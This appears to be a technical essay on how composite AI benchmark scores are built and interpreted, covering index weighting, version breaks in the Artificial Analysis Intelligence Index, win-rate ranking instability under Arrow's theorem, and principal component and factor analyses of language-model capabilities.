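The points table in a decathlon defines what counts as a good all-round performance. If officials changed the table, a different athlete might win, but the change wouldn't correct a measurement error, because the table doesn't estimate a hidden quantity. When a doctor estimates fitness from a pulse rate and a running time, however, a bad formula gives a wrong answer, because the patient's fitness doesn't depend on the formula.

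A composite of benchmarks can either define what it measures or estimate an existing ability. If it defines what it measures, its weights are judgments about how much each type of work matters, and people with different needs can reasonably choose different weights. If it estimates an existing ability, researchers choose the weights to reduce error. They can derive them from the data, as in principal component analysis and factor analysis, and check the result against tests they left out. Removing a test from the first kind of composite changes what it measures, but removing one from a good estimate should barely change the result, since the remaining tests reflect the same ability.

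A rise in a defining composite therefore shows that models have improved at the chosen mix of tasks, but it does not by itself show that one underlying ability has improved.

The standard guide to these choices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It comes from economic and social statistics, where governments rank countries on composites of measures such as health, education and innovation. The handbook advises builders to define what they want to measure before they collect any data. It treats all weights as value judgements, including equal weights, which are easy to mistake for a neutral choice. Equal weights can also double-count an ability that several tests measure. For example, an equally weighted index of five mathematics tests and one coding test is largely a mathematics index.

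The handbook also warns that the weights in a sum determine how much of a gain on one test offsets a loss on another. With equal weights on raw scores, a model can make up for losing 10 points on one test by gaining 10 on another. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which applies voting theory to benchmarks, asks whether high performance on one task should compensate for low performance on another. Perhaps it should in a general ranking, but if a model will handle both diagnosis and drug doses, an excellent score on one doesn't make up for a poor score on the other.

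### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of nine tests. In version 5.0.1 (November 2026), four categories each carry a quarter of the weight.

| Category | Test | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects that span several weeks | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business applications | 5% |
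| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work on the command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt | 40 of the harder physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recalling facts (10%), avoiding hallucination (5%) | 15% |
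| General | HLE-Diamond | Expert questions without answer options | 10% |

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, using the same prompts and settings for every model as far as possible. This avoids missing scores and avoids mixing results from different harnesses. Its index mainly tests English text. Artificial Analysis measures visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately.

AA-Briefcase results are Elo ratings, which come partly from comparing two models' work on the same task, so they have to be converted to percentages before they enter the index. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 25%. Ratings below 500 count as 0% and those above 2,500 as 100%. Between those limits, a gain of 100 Elo points adds 5 points to the AA-Briefcase score and, at a weight of 15%, 0.75 points to the index. A different range would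 change how much each Elo point adds to the index, even if the official weight stayed the same.

The index is closer to a definition of intelligence than an estimate of an existing ability, although Artificial Analysis (2026) describes it as a "synthesis metric for assessing model intelligence and tracking AI progress". Its round weights reflect a judgement that four kinds of work matter equally, and earlier versions reflected different ones. Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, each with its own weights.

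A component's official weight can be a poor guide to its influence on a particular comparison. On version 4.3 of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 53, six points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The results that Artificial Analysis published for the components show where most of the gain came from:

| Component of version 4.3 | Gain from Sol to Astra | Weight | Points added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
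| AA-Omniscience, avoiding hallucination | 41 | 5% | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 19 | 10% | 1.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 9 | 5% | 0.5 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 4 | 10% | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 4 | 10% | 0.4 |

Two components that together carry 15% of the weight supplied about four of the six points. About a third of Astra's gain in "intelligence" came from its lower hallucination rate. That improvement is valuable, but anyone measuring how much better Astra reasons would want to count it separately.

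Totals also hide differences between kinds of work. Raschka, an AI researcher who publishes profiles of language models, reports that on version 5.0 Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general tasks. Its total of 26.0 is more than five points away from each of these scores.

### Scores from different versions

The Intelligence Index has changed many times. When Artificial Analysis released version 4.0 in January 2026, it dropped MMLU-Pro and two other tests and added harder ones. The Decoder reported that the best score fell from 73 to 50. By version 5.0 in October, none of the tests in version 4.0 remained in its original form.

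When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published model scores on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis soon published scores for the same models on version 4.3.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −12.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8.2 |
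| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −13.9 |

Astra's score fell from 61 to 53 because the tests became harder, so plotting the two numbers on one chart would wrongly suggest that the model got worse. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, which uses the categories of version 5, gives the latest score as 57. Adding that score to the chart would wrongly suggest that the model then improved.

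Economists join old and new versions of a price index by measuring both over the same period and adjusting for the difference. That works badly here because the models' scores fell by different amounts. Linking the versions through Fable 5.1 would add 12.7 points to scores on version 4.3, while linking them through Astra would add 8.2. That 4.5-point difference is larger than the gap between first and fourth place on version 4.3. Astra also moved from behind Opus 5 and Fable 5 on the old version to ahead of both on the new one.

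Even a change of grader can affect a model's score. For version 4.1.1 of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated one test and used a newer language model to check the answers on three others. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but the score of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rose by 2.7 points.

A fixed index would avoid these breaks but would gradually saturate. Artificial Analysis (2026) held back updates for a time to keep its index stable through several major launches. It then removed GPQA Diamond as saturated and doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, to make targeting harder for developers. These are good reasons to change an index, but the old and new scores still aren't comparable. Measuring a trend requires scoring all the models on one version, and Artificial Analysis does rescore the leading older models.

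### Ranking by wins

Some composites avoid the problem of scales by using only the order of the models on each test. Stanford's HELM project has used the mean win rate, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. With *m* models and *n* tests, it is

win rate = number of wins / ((m − 1) × n)

A model wins a comparison when it scores better than one other model on one test. The method ignores the size of the difference, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 40. This allows it to combine tests that report percentages, Elo ratings or times.

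The drawback is that a model's result depends on which other models are in the table. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, illustrate this with nine tests and three models, here called X, Y and Z. From best to worst, the order is X, Y, Z on four tests, Y, Z, X on three, and Z, X, Y on two. X and Y each win 10 of their 18 comparisons with the other two models, so they tie for first place.

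A fourth model, W, is then added, and it finishes behind Y on every test but ahead of X on the three tests where X had been last. Y wins all nine of its comparisons with W, and X wins only six. Y now leads with 19 wins out of 27 to X's 16, although neither model's scores have changed.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used real HELM data to show that adding one model to a ranking can reverse the order of two others. They ranked models on high-school world history questions by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and length of answer, which gives the same order as the mean win rate. Among 15 models, Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of those two, only Claude 3 Opus lost a place on speed. GPT-3.5 moved up to fourth overall and Claude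 3 Opus dropped to fifth.

Gordienko and colleagues found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects in MMLU. Faster models are often less accurate, so reversals should be rarer in a composite made only of ability tests. If one model beats another on every test, adding another model to the comparison cannot reverse their order.

Win rates are unsuitable for measuring progress over time. An unchanged model's win rate falls as better models join, and a new model that beats all the others gets 100% whether it is slightly or vastly better. Standardised scores also shift as new models join, though less. Artificial Analysis limits this kind of drift by freezing each model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model enters the index.

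### The trade-off between diversity and stability

The instability of win rates has a theoretical explanation in Arrow's theorem, a result from 1950 about elections. Zhang and Hardt apply it to benchmarks by treating models as candidates and tests as voters. The theorem states that, with at least three models, no method of combining rankings can always meet four conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking for every possible combination of test results.
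- It puts one model above another if every test does.
- No single test determines the whole result.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two.

The mean win rate fails the last condition. The theorem does not cover averages of scores, because they use more than rankings, but Zhang and Hardt show that they have a related weakness. Random errors in a test's answer key shrink the gaps between models without changing their expected order. If half of the answers in the key to the first test in the example of models A and B were random, A's lead on that test would shrink from 10 points to 5, and B would lead the plain average by 1.5 points. A test with a faulty key has less influence on the average, even when it still ranks the models correctly.

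Zhang and Hardt measured how serious these problems are in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. Their measure of diversity is 0 when all the component tests rank the models identically and about 1 when the rankings are unrelated. Their measure of sensitivity is the largest change in the final ranking that irrelevant changes could cause. These irrelevant changes are random noise in the answer key for benchmarks that average scores, and the addition of weaker models for those that combine rankings.

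The more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive, and so less stable. One extreme is a benchmark that repeats a single test many times, which is perfectly stable but has no diversity. The other is a set of tests with random rankings. Every existing benchmark fell on or above the straight line between these extremes, so none combined diversity and stability better than a simple mixture of the two would.

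Sensitivity measures how far a ranking could move in the worst case, not how far it usually moves, and nobody deliberately adds noise or weak models to a benchmark in the most damaging way. The trade-off still limits what a composite can offer. If its tests agree, the ranking is stable, but one of them could nearly have provided it alone, while combining tests that disagree adds information and makes the ranking depend more on how the composite is built.

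Social Foundations of Computation, the research group behind the result, turned its measures into *BenchBench* (2024), a software package and continuing comparison of composite benchmarks. Gordienko and colleagues instead asked when the conflict in Arrow's theorem disappears. They studied pairwise majority, which puts one model above another if it does better on more of the measures. A third model cannot affect that comparison, but the results can form a cycle. On formal logic questions, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length.

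Circles cannot occur if the measures have a suitable structure. For example, the models might fit on a line where each measure's rankings peak at one model and fall steadily on both sides. A line from small, fast models to large, accurate ones might have this property. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures in HELM's MMLU data and found such a structure across all 57 subjects in 1,426 (41%). A stable ranking is therefore sometimes possible, but builders have to check their own data for the structure.

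### Sensitivity checks

More generally, the OECD handbook recommends recalculating any composite under many reasonable alternatives, such as leaving out a test, filling in missing data differently, or changing the scale and the weights, and reporting how much the results change. A lead is credible if it holds under nearly all the alternatives, but not if it appears only under the published weights.

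Mistral Large 4's total on the Intelligence Index, for example, depends on how the categories are weighted. If one category had a weight of 40% and the other three 20% each, the total would range from 23.4, with science at 40%, to 29.0, with knowledge work at 40%. A buyer should therefore not read much into a two-point gap between this model and another with a different mix of category scores.

Three successive versions of the Intelligence Index all rank Astra above Sol, but they give different measures of the pace of progress. Astra's lead was 0.3 points on version 4.1.1, about 4 on version 4.2 and about 6 on version 4.3, so the measured gain from one model to the next differs by a factor of about 20.

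## Principal components and factor analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) and factor analysis derive a composite's weights from the correlations between benchmarks instead of from someone's judgement. PCA finds the weighted sums of scores that vary most across models. Factor analysis estimates unobserved abilities that would explain these correlations. They often rank models similarly, but they rest on different assumptions, and their percentages of explained variance are easy to confuse.

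### From a table of scores to components and factors

Both methods start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers usually standardise the columns, which gives every benchmark a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Without this step, the benchmarks with the widest spread dominate. In the earlier example with four imaginary models, test A would account for 96% of the combined variance of tests A and B.

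The next step is to calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks and arrange the results in a square table, the correlation matrix. PCA uses this matrix to find the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models:

component score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₚzₚ

Here zⱼ is a model's standardised score on benchmark *j*, wⱼ is that benchmark's weight, and *p* is the number of benchmarks. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights could raise the variance without limit. The variance of a component is its eigenvalue. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the total variance is *p*, and a component's share of it is the eigenvalue divided by *p*. The second component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variance. The process can continue until there are as many components as benchmarks.

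Factor analysis works in the other direction and treats each score as the result of hidden causes:

zⱼ = λⱼ₁f₁ + λⱼ₂f₂ + … + uⱼ

The factors f₁, f₂ and so on are abilities that several benchmarks share. The loading λⱼ₁ measures how strongly benchmark *j* is related to the first factor. The last term, uⱼ, is the part of the score unique to the benchmark, including measurement error. The method finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlation matrix, then estimates each model's position on the factors.

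Kearns shows that PCA resembles a factor model with the unique part, uⱼ, set to zero. If a benchmark's prompt confuses some models, factor analysis can assign the effect to uⱼ. PCA has no such term, so the effect can end up in the components meant to represent ability.

### Three benchmarks, worked both ways

Suppose that three benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.7.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
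|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benchmark 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Benchmark 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

The benchmarks are interchangeable, so the first component gives them equal weights. The squared weights must add up to 1, so each weight is 1/√3, or about 0.577. The component's variance is the squared weight times the sum of all nine numbers in the matrix, or 1/3 × 7.2 = 2.4. The total variance is 3, so the first component captures 80% of it. The other two capture 10% each.

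In a model with one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. If every correlation is 0.7 and the loadings are equal, each loading is √0.7, or about 0.837. The factor then explains 70% of each benchmark's variance, and therefore 70% of the total variance. The remaining 30% is unique to each benchmark, so the factor explains 100% of the common variance, which is the part the benchmarks share.

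The component's share is higher because it is a sum of actual scores, which include each test's unique part. Of the component's variance of 2.4, 2.1 comes from the common factor and 0.3 from the unique parts.

A model's component score is 0.577 times the sum of its three standardised scores. Its factor score, by the usual formula, is 0.349 times the same sum. A model one standard deviation above the mean on every benchmark therefore scores 1.73 with PCA and 1.05 with factor analysis. Both methods rank the models identically because each weights the three benchmarks equally. When some benchmarks correlate more strongly than others, the two sets of weights differ, and the methods can rank models differently.

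The example also shows why a composite is statistically better than a single benchmark. One benchmark shares 70% of its variance with the factor. The factor score from three benchmarks shares 87.5%, and the score from ten similar benchmarks would share 96%, because the parts unique to each benchmark tend to cancel when added together. This works only if the benchmarks don't share those parts. If all ten used the same misleading prompt format, its effect would not cancel, and the analysis would count it as part of the common factor.

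PCA produces a first component even when the benchmarks have nothing in common. If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the common factor explains a share *r* of the total variance, while the first component captures *r* + (1 − *r*)/*p*, where *p* is the number of benchmarks.

| Correlation between benchmarks | Common factor | First component, 3 benchmarks | First component, 12 benchmarks |
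|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 53% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 80% | 73% |

When there are only three benchmarks, a first component that explains a third of the variance is not evidence of a shared ability. With a dozen strongly correlated benchmarks, principal components and factor analysis give similar figures for the share of variance explained.

### Percentages with different denominators

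Published studies often report that one dimension "explains" some percentage of the variance without making clear whether they mean total or common variance. Zhu gives enough detail to calculate several such figures from one table, which has 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks:

| Figure | Share |
|---|---|
| First principal component, of total variance | 79.4% |
| First of three factors, of total variance | 64.9% |
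| First of three factors, of common variance | 74.5% |
| Only factor in a one-factor model, of common variance | 100% |

The three factors have sums of squared loadings of 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, which total 10.45. The first factor therefore accounts for 74.5% of the common variance (7.79/10.45) and 64.9% of the total variance (7.79/12). The last figure in the table is 100% by definition, because a single factor accounts for all the common variance in its model, even if the benchmarks barely correlate.

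The scale of the scores also affects the result. The first factor's share of common variance rose from 74.5% to 91.8% when Zhu converted the scores to logits, and to 94.5% with ranks. Two studies can therefore differ by 15 or 20 percentage points solely because of their methods.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

Most components or factors in a table capture little variance, so researchers need a rule for how many to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every component that captures more variance than a single standardised benchmark, which means an eigenvalue above 1. In the three-benchmark example, the eigenvalues are 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the rule keeps one component. Researchers can also plot the eigenvalues in descending order, which is called a scree plot, and keep the components before the curve flattens out. This requires judgement when the curve has no sharp bend.

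Parallel analysis compares the eigenvalues with what chance would produce. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real table, and keeps a dimension only if its eigenvalue is higher than in nearly all the random tables. Zhu used the 95th percentile of the random results as the threshold:

| Dimension | Eigenvalue in the benchmark data | Threshold from random data |
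|---|---|---|
| First | 9.53 | 1.79 |
| Second | 0.91 | 1.57 |

Only the first dimension passes. Kaiser's rule also keeps only that dimension here, but it can keep too many. The thresholds show that in a table of this size, chance alone can produce two eigenvalues well above 1, and Kaiser's rule would keep both.

Another rule, the Bayesian information criterion, favours models that fit the data well and penalises extra parameters. It selected four factors for the same 12 benchmarks. Zhu attributes this to the criterion's tendency to keep factors that account for very little common variance.

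The number of factors that parallel analysis keeps also depends on the number of models. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and parallel analysis kept five factors. With thousands of models, chance correlations are tiny, so parallel analysis can keep even a weak factor. A factor it keeps is probably more than random noise, but the factor's share of the variance is a better guide to how much it matters.

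### Rotation

When an analysis keeps more than one factor, the data cannot settle exactly what the factors are. Different sets of loadings can reproduce the same correlations equally well, and moving from one set to another is called rotation. Suppose that two mathematics tests correlate at 0.65, as do two coding tests, and that each mathematics test correlates with each coding test at 0.33. Three descriptions fit these numbers equally well:

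| Solution | Loadings of each mathematics test | Loadings of each coding test | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | 0.70 and 0.40 | 0.70 and −0.40 | 0 |
| Orthogonal rotation | 0.78 and 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.78 | 0 |
| Oblique rotation | 0.81 and 0 | 0 and 0.81 | 0.51 |

Before rotation, the analysis gives a general factor and a smaller one that contrasts mathematics with coding. An orthogonal rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated, turns them into a mainly mathematical factor and a mainly coding factor. An oblique rotation lets the factors correlate, so one factor is enough to describe each test, and the overlap between mathematics and coding appears as a correlation of 0.51 between the factors.

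Rotation can make a dominant factor disappear. In this example, the general factor accounts for 75% of the common variance before rotation, but each factor accounts for 50% after the orthogonal rotation, even though the predicted correlations are the same. Zhu measured the first factor's share before rotation, and used an oblique rotation to interpret the factors because some of them correlated at about 0.7.

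The sign of a component or factor is also arbitrary. Multiplying all the weights by −1 leaves the variance the same but reverses the ranking of models, so researchers usually choose the sign that makes higher scores mean greater ability.

### Missing scores

Neither method, in its basic form, can use a table with missing scores. The simplest solution is to drop every model that lacks a score. Kearns lost only 181 of 4,576 models this way, and found no sign that they differed from the rest in size, release date or overall performance. Zhu could keep only 96 of the leaderboard's 548 configurations, because the rest lacked a score on at least one of the 12 benchmarks. Adding MMMU-Pro, the test of exam questions with pictures, would have cut the number to 66 or fewer. Dropping incomplete rows avoids invented scores, but the results then apply only to the models that remain.

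The alternative is imputation, or filling each gap with an estimate. Iterative PCA starts by filling each gap with the benchmark's average. It then fits one or more components, replaces each estimate with the score the components predict, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Nearest-neighbour imputation finds the models with the most similar results on other benchmarks and averages their scores on the missing one.

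If a model is unexpectedly bad at video but nobody has tested it on video, either technique will probably give it an ordinary video score. Filling many gaps can therefore make benchmarks appear to agree more than they do. Parallel analysis can account for this if the researcher deletes the same cells from the random tables and fills them by the same method.

### Using components to predict other tasks

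Components can be useful even if nobody knows what abilities they represent. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used them to predict how models would do on tasks outside the original table. They studied 77 open base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, from 21 families, such as the different sizes of Llama 2. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages.

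The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together about 97%. Ruan and colleagues describe the first as a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second as emphasising mathematics and coding, and the third as mainly programming. They used iterative PCA to fill in the missing scores, which were less than 1% of the data, so imputation can have had little effect on the results. They did not scale the benchmarks to have equal variance. Scores ranged from about 27% to 89% on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, but from about 32% to 60% on TruthfulQA. HellaSwag therefore had more influence on the components, and the 80% is not directly comparable with a figure from standardised scores.

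To predict accuracy on a new task, Ruan and colleagues put a weighted sum of the three components into a logistic curve:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃)))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's component scores, and α and the βs are constants fitted for each task. In the main experiments, Ruan and colleagues fitted the constants using 47 models that took no more computation to train than the smallest Llama 2. They then predicted the results of 30 models trained with more computation.

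This was a demanding test because some of the tasks were known for sudden jumps in performance, which researchers call emergent abilities. These tasks included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues removed a related mathematics benchmark from the components and fitted the curve to even weaker models. The components still predicted the stronger models' results much better than training compute did. A steep but smooth curve can look like a jump when there are only a few models, but 77 models are enough to show its shape. The forecast was less accurate for transcribing words into phonetic symbols, perhaps because none of the eight benchmarks tests anything similar.

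The same method, applied to models trained to follow instructions, predicted performance on two collections of agent tasks. The predictions for GPT-4 were close, although they were based only on much weaker models, and they relied heavily on the programming benchmark. This gives some support to the idea that simple tests can predict more complex work, but the sample had fewer than 30 models and Ruan and colleagues held out only the top 10%, so the evidence comes from a handful of models.

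Predictions made in advance are more convincing because nobody can adjust the method to fit the answers. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up well. Those for mathematics problems without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat off, but still better than forecasts based on compute. The components also gave reasonable forecasts on three harder benchmarks, GPQA, MATH and BBH. Ruan and colleagues left out MMLU-Pro because it would have been too easy to predict from the existing benchmarks.

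The study also gives evidence for and against using a single number. The first component distinguished models across at least five orders of magnitude of training compute. Neither HellaSwag nor MMLU could cover that range alone, because HellaSwag scores level off among large models and small models score no better than chance on MMLU. But predictions were most reliable with three components. The second and third account for less than a fifth of the variance, yet they contain information about particular tasks that a single score would lose.

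Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for contamination. If a model has memorised answers from one of the eight benchmarks, its component scores will be too high, and so will its predicted accuracy elsewhere. All the models they studied date from before September 2024, so the study does not show whether the same curves fit today's reasoning models.

### An independent test of the method

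Kearns later compared components with two other predictors on the BBH tasks. Each of the 19 tasks took a turn as the one to predict, with the other 18 supplying five components. Kearns fitted a prediction to the 80% of models that did worst on the chosen task and tested it on the best 20%. One alternative used only the number of parameters. The other used factors, with a unique part for each task, and let model size influence them. Errors are the average squared differences on a scale similar to logits:

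| Predictor | Average error, 19 tasks | Average error without the "temporal sequences" task |
|---|---|---|
| Factors linked to model size | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Principal components | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

The components did better than model size on every task, which supports the main claim of Ruan and colleagues with a different and much larger set of models. The advantage of factors over components is less certain. Factors did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant, and about 70% of that difference came from a single task on working out when events happened.

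Kearns expected factors to predict better than components because factors separate shared ability from what is specific to each task. The experiment can't show whether this is why they did, since the factor model also used transformed scores and information about model size, while the components came from raw scores. All 19 tasks were also multiple-choice questions from one collection, so predicting one from the others is easier than predicting performance on an unfamiliar kind of work.

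### Claude models and the second component

In an analysis for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham applied PCA to a more varied set of benchmarks, including computer use, video and research mathematics. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, using each model's highest score on each benchmark. He converted percentage scores to logits, then filled in each model's missing scores from that model's five nearest neighbours, giving more weight to the most similar ones.

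The first component captured about half the variance in Burnham's data, compared with nearly 80% in the study by Ruan and colleagues. The gap could arise because Burnham's benchmarks cover more kinds of work, and because Ruan and colleagues included models from 70 million to 180 billion parameters, and such large differences in size affect scores on almost every test. The first component's share depends on which models and benchmarks are analyzed, so a lower share in a later study is not evidence that AI abilities have become less unified.

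All the weights in Burnham's first component are positive and fairly even. Twelve benchmarks account for 80% of the total weight, with individual weights ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. An equally weighted average of the same benchmarks would probably rank the models similarly.

The second component is a contrast, with positive weights for some benchmarks and negative weights for others. Its largest weights are:

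| Benchmark | Kind of task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work by an agent | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Simple physics from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about video | −0.35 |

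A high score on this component means a model is better at agentic tasks than its results in vision and mathematics would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham called the dimension "Claudiness". It describes a model's relative strengths rather than its overall ability, so GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini are both near the bottom.

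The evidence for this second dimension is weak. Parallel analysis put it on the borderline of what random data would produce, and all the later components looked like noise. Imputation adds to the uncertainty. The published weights cover 18 benchmarks, so a model with the minimum eight scores has at least ten estimated ones. If few models took the computer-use tests, the pattern could depend heavily on which models were used as neighbours.

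The pattern is more believable because the analysis grouped Anthropic's models together without information about who made them, and Anthropic was known for concentrating on agentic coding. Burnham regards the result as slight support for the "contingent" world, in which developers work on each ability separately.

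## How many abilities the scores contain, and what the largest dimension reflects

Burnham found one large dimension in benchmark scores and weak evidence of a second. Other researchers have counted between one and eight. The number matters because one composite can track a single ability, but if the scores contain several, the composite can rise while some of them do not improve.

### Counts from one to eight

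The question comes from the study of human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general ability as the cause. According to Krakauer, the first principal component of human test scores typically captures 40% to 60% of the variance.

*Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied factor analysis to language models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) did the same with a much larger sample. Zhu and Krakauer report that the average correlation among their twelve tests was 0.73 and that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analysed a wider range of tasks, including summaries, dialogue and legal documents. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues,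 2026) used answers to individual questions from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

| Study | Models | Tests | How the researchers set the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Parallel analysis | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Structure specified in advance | A general factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Kaiser's rule and an 85% variance threshold | Eight factors |
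| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks from BBH | Parallel analysis | Five factors |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 benchmarks | Six structures specified in advance and compared | A general factor and one for each benchmark |

The rule for keeping factors explains part of the spread. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, but when a table has almost as many tests as models, chance alone produces many such eigenvalues. In a table of random numbers for 60 models and 44 tests, about 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1. Maimon and colleagues also used a threshold for the share of variance explained, and they do not claim that eight is the only correct number of factors.

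Parallel analysis keeps only factors stronger than those expected by chance. Weaker factors can pass this test in larger samples, which may be why Kearns found five factors and Zhu found only one.

Maimon and colleagues treat their eight factors as uncorrelated, which can split a general ability among several of them, as in the earlier example of rotation. Their result is therefore compatible with one dominant dimension. Some of the factors may also reflect difficulty more than subject. The first includes a test of paraphrases from news stories and a test about legal contracts, and Maimon and colleagues suggest they are grouped together because both are fairly easy. Two tests that ask whether one text follows from another, by contrast, belong to different factors.

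When researchers specify the structure in advance, the number of factors depends partly on their design. Hardy and colleagues studied six benchmarks and specified a general factor plus one factor for each benchmark, which makes seven. With ten benchmarks, the same structure would have had eleven.

### A general factor and what remains beneath it

Hardy and colleagues instead asked how the abilities relate to one another. They compared six possible structures on two measures. The first is the structure's error in reproducing the correlations between questions. The second is how well it separates right from wrong answers that were not used to fit it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

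| Structure | Misfit (lower is better) | Prediction of unseen answers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six abilities that depend on a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability and six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability and six correlated specific ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

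The most flexible structure, in the last row, fits the correlations best but predicts unseen answers poorly, a sign that it has fitted accidents in the data. Six unrelated abilities predict well but cannot account for the correlations between benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues prefer the fifth structure, which statisticians call a bifactor model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·g + c·s − b)))

Here g is the model's general ability, s is its ability specific to the question's benchmark, b is the question's difficulty, and a and c measure how strongly the question depends on each ability. The third structure does almost as well, so the comparison is stronger evidence for a general factor than for this particular structure.

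The benchmark names are an imperfect guide to the specific abilities. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the flexible structures still fitted well. All six structures also underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks correlate.

Hardy and colleagues then estimated how each ability changes with model size, adjusting for the type of tuning and who submitted the model. The stability of this slope runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means the slope hardly varies.

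| Ability | Change with ten times as many parameters | Stability of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | +1.05 | 0.97 |
| Specific to MMLU-Pro | +0.52 | 0.57 |
| Specific to MATH Level 5 | +0.13 | 0.18 |
| Specific to GPQA | +0.07 | 0.20 |
| Specific to MuSR (informal reasoning) | +0.04 | 0.07 |
| Specific to BBH | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Specific to IFEval (following instructions) | −0.08 | 0.39 |

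Once the general factor is removed, only the MMLU-Pro factor still rises clearly with model size. The slopes for the other specific factors are close to zero. Hardy and colleagues describe the MuSR slope as negative in their text, but it is a small positive number in their table, so their suggestion that larger models lose some informal reasoning has little support.

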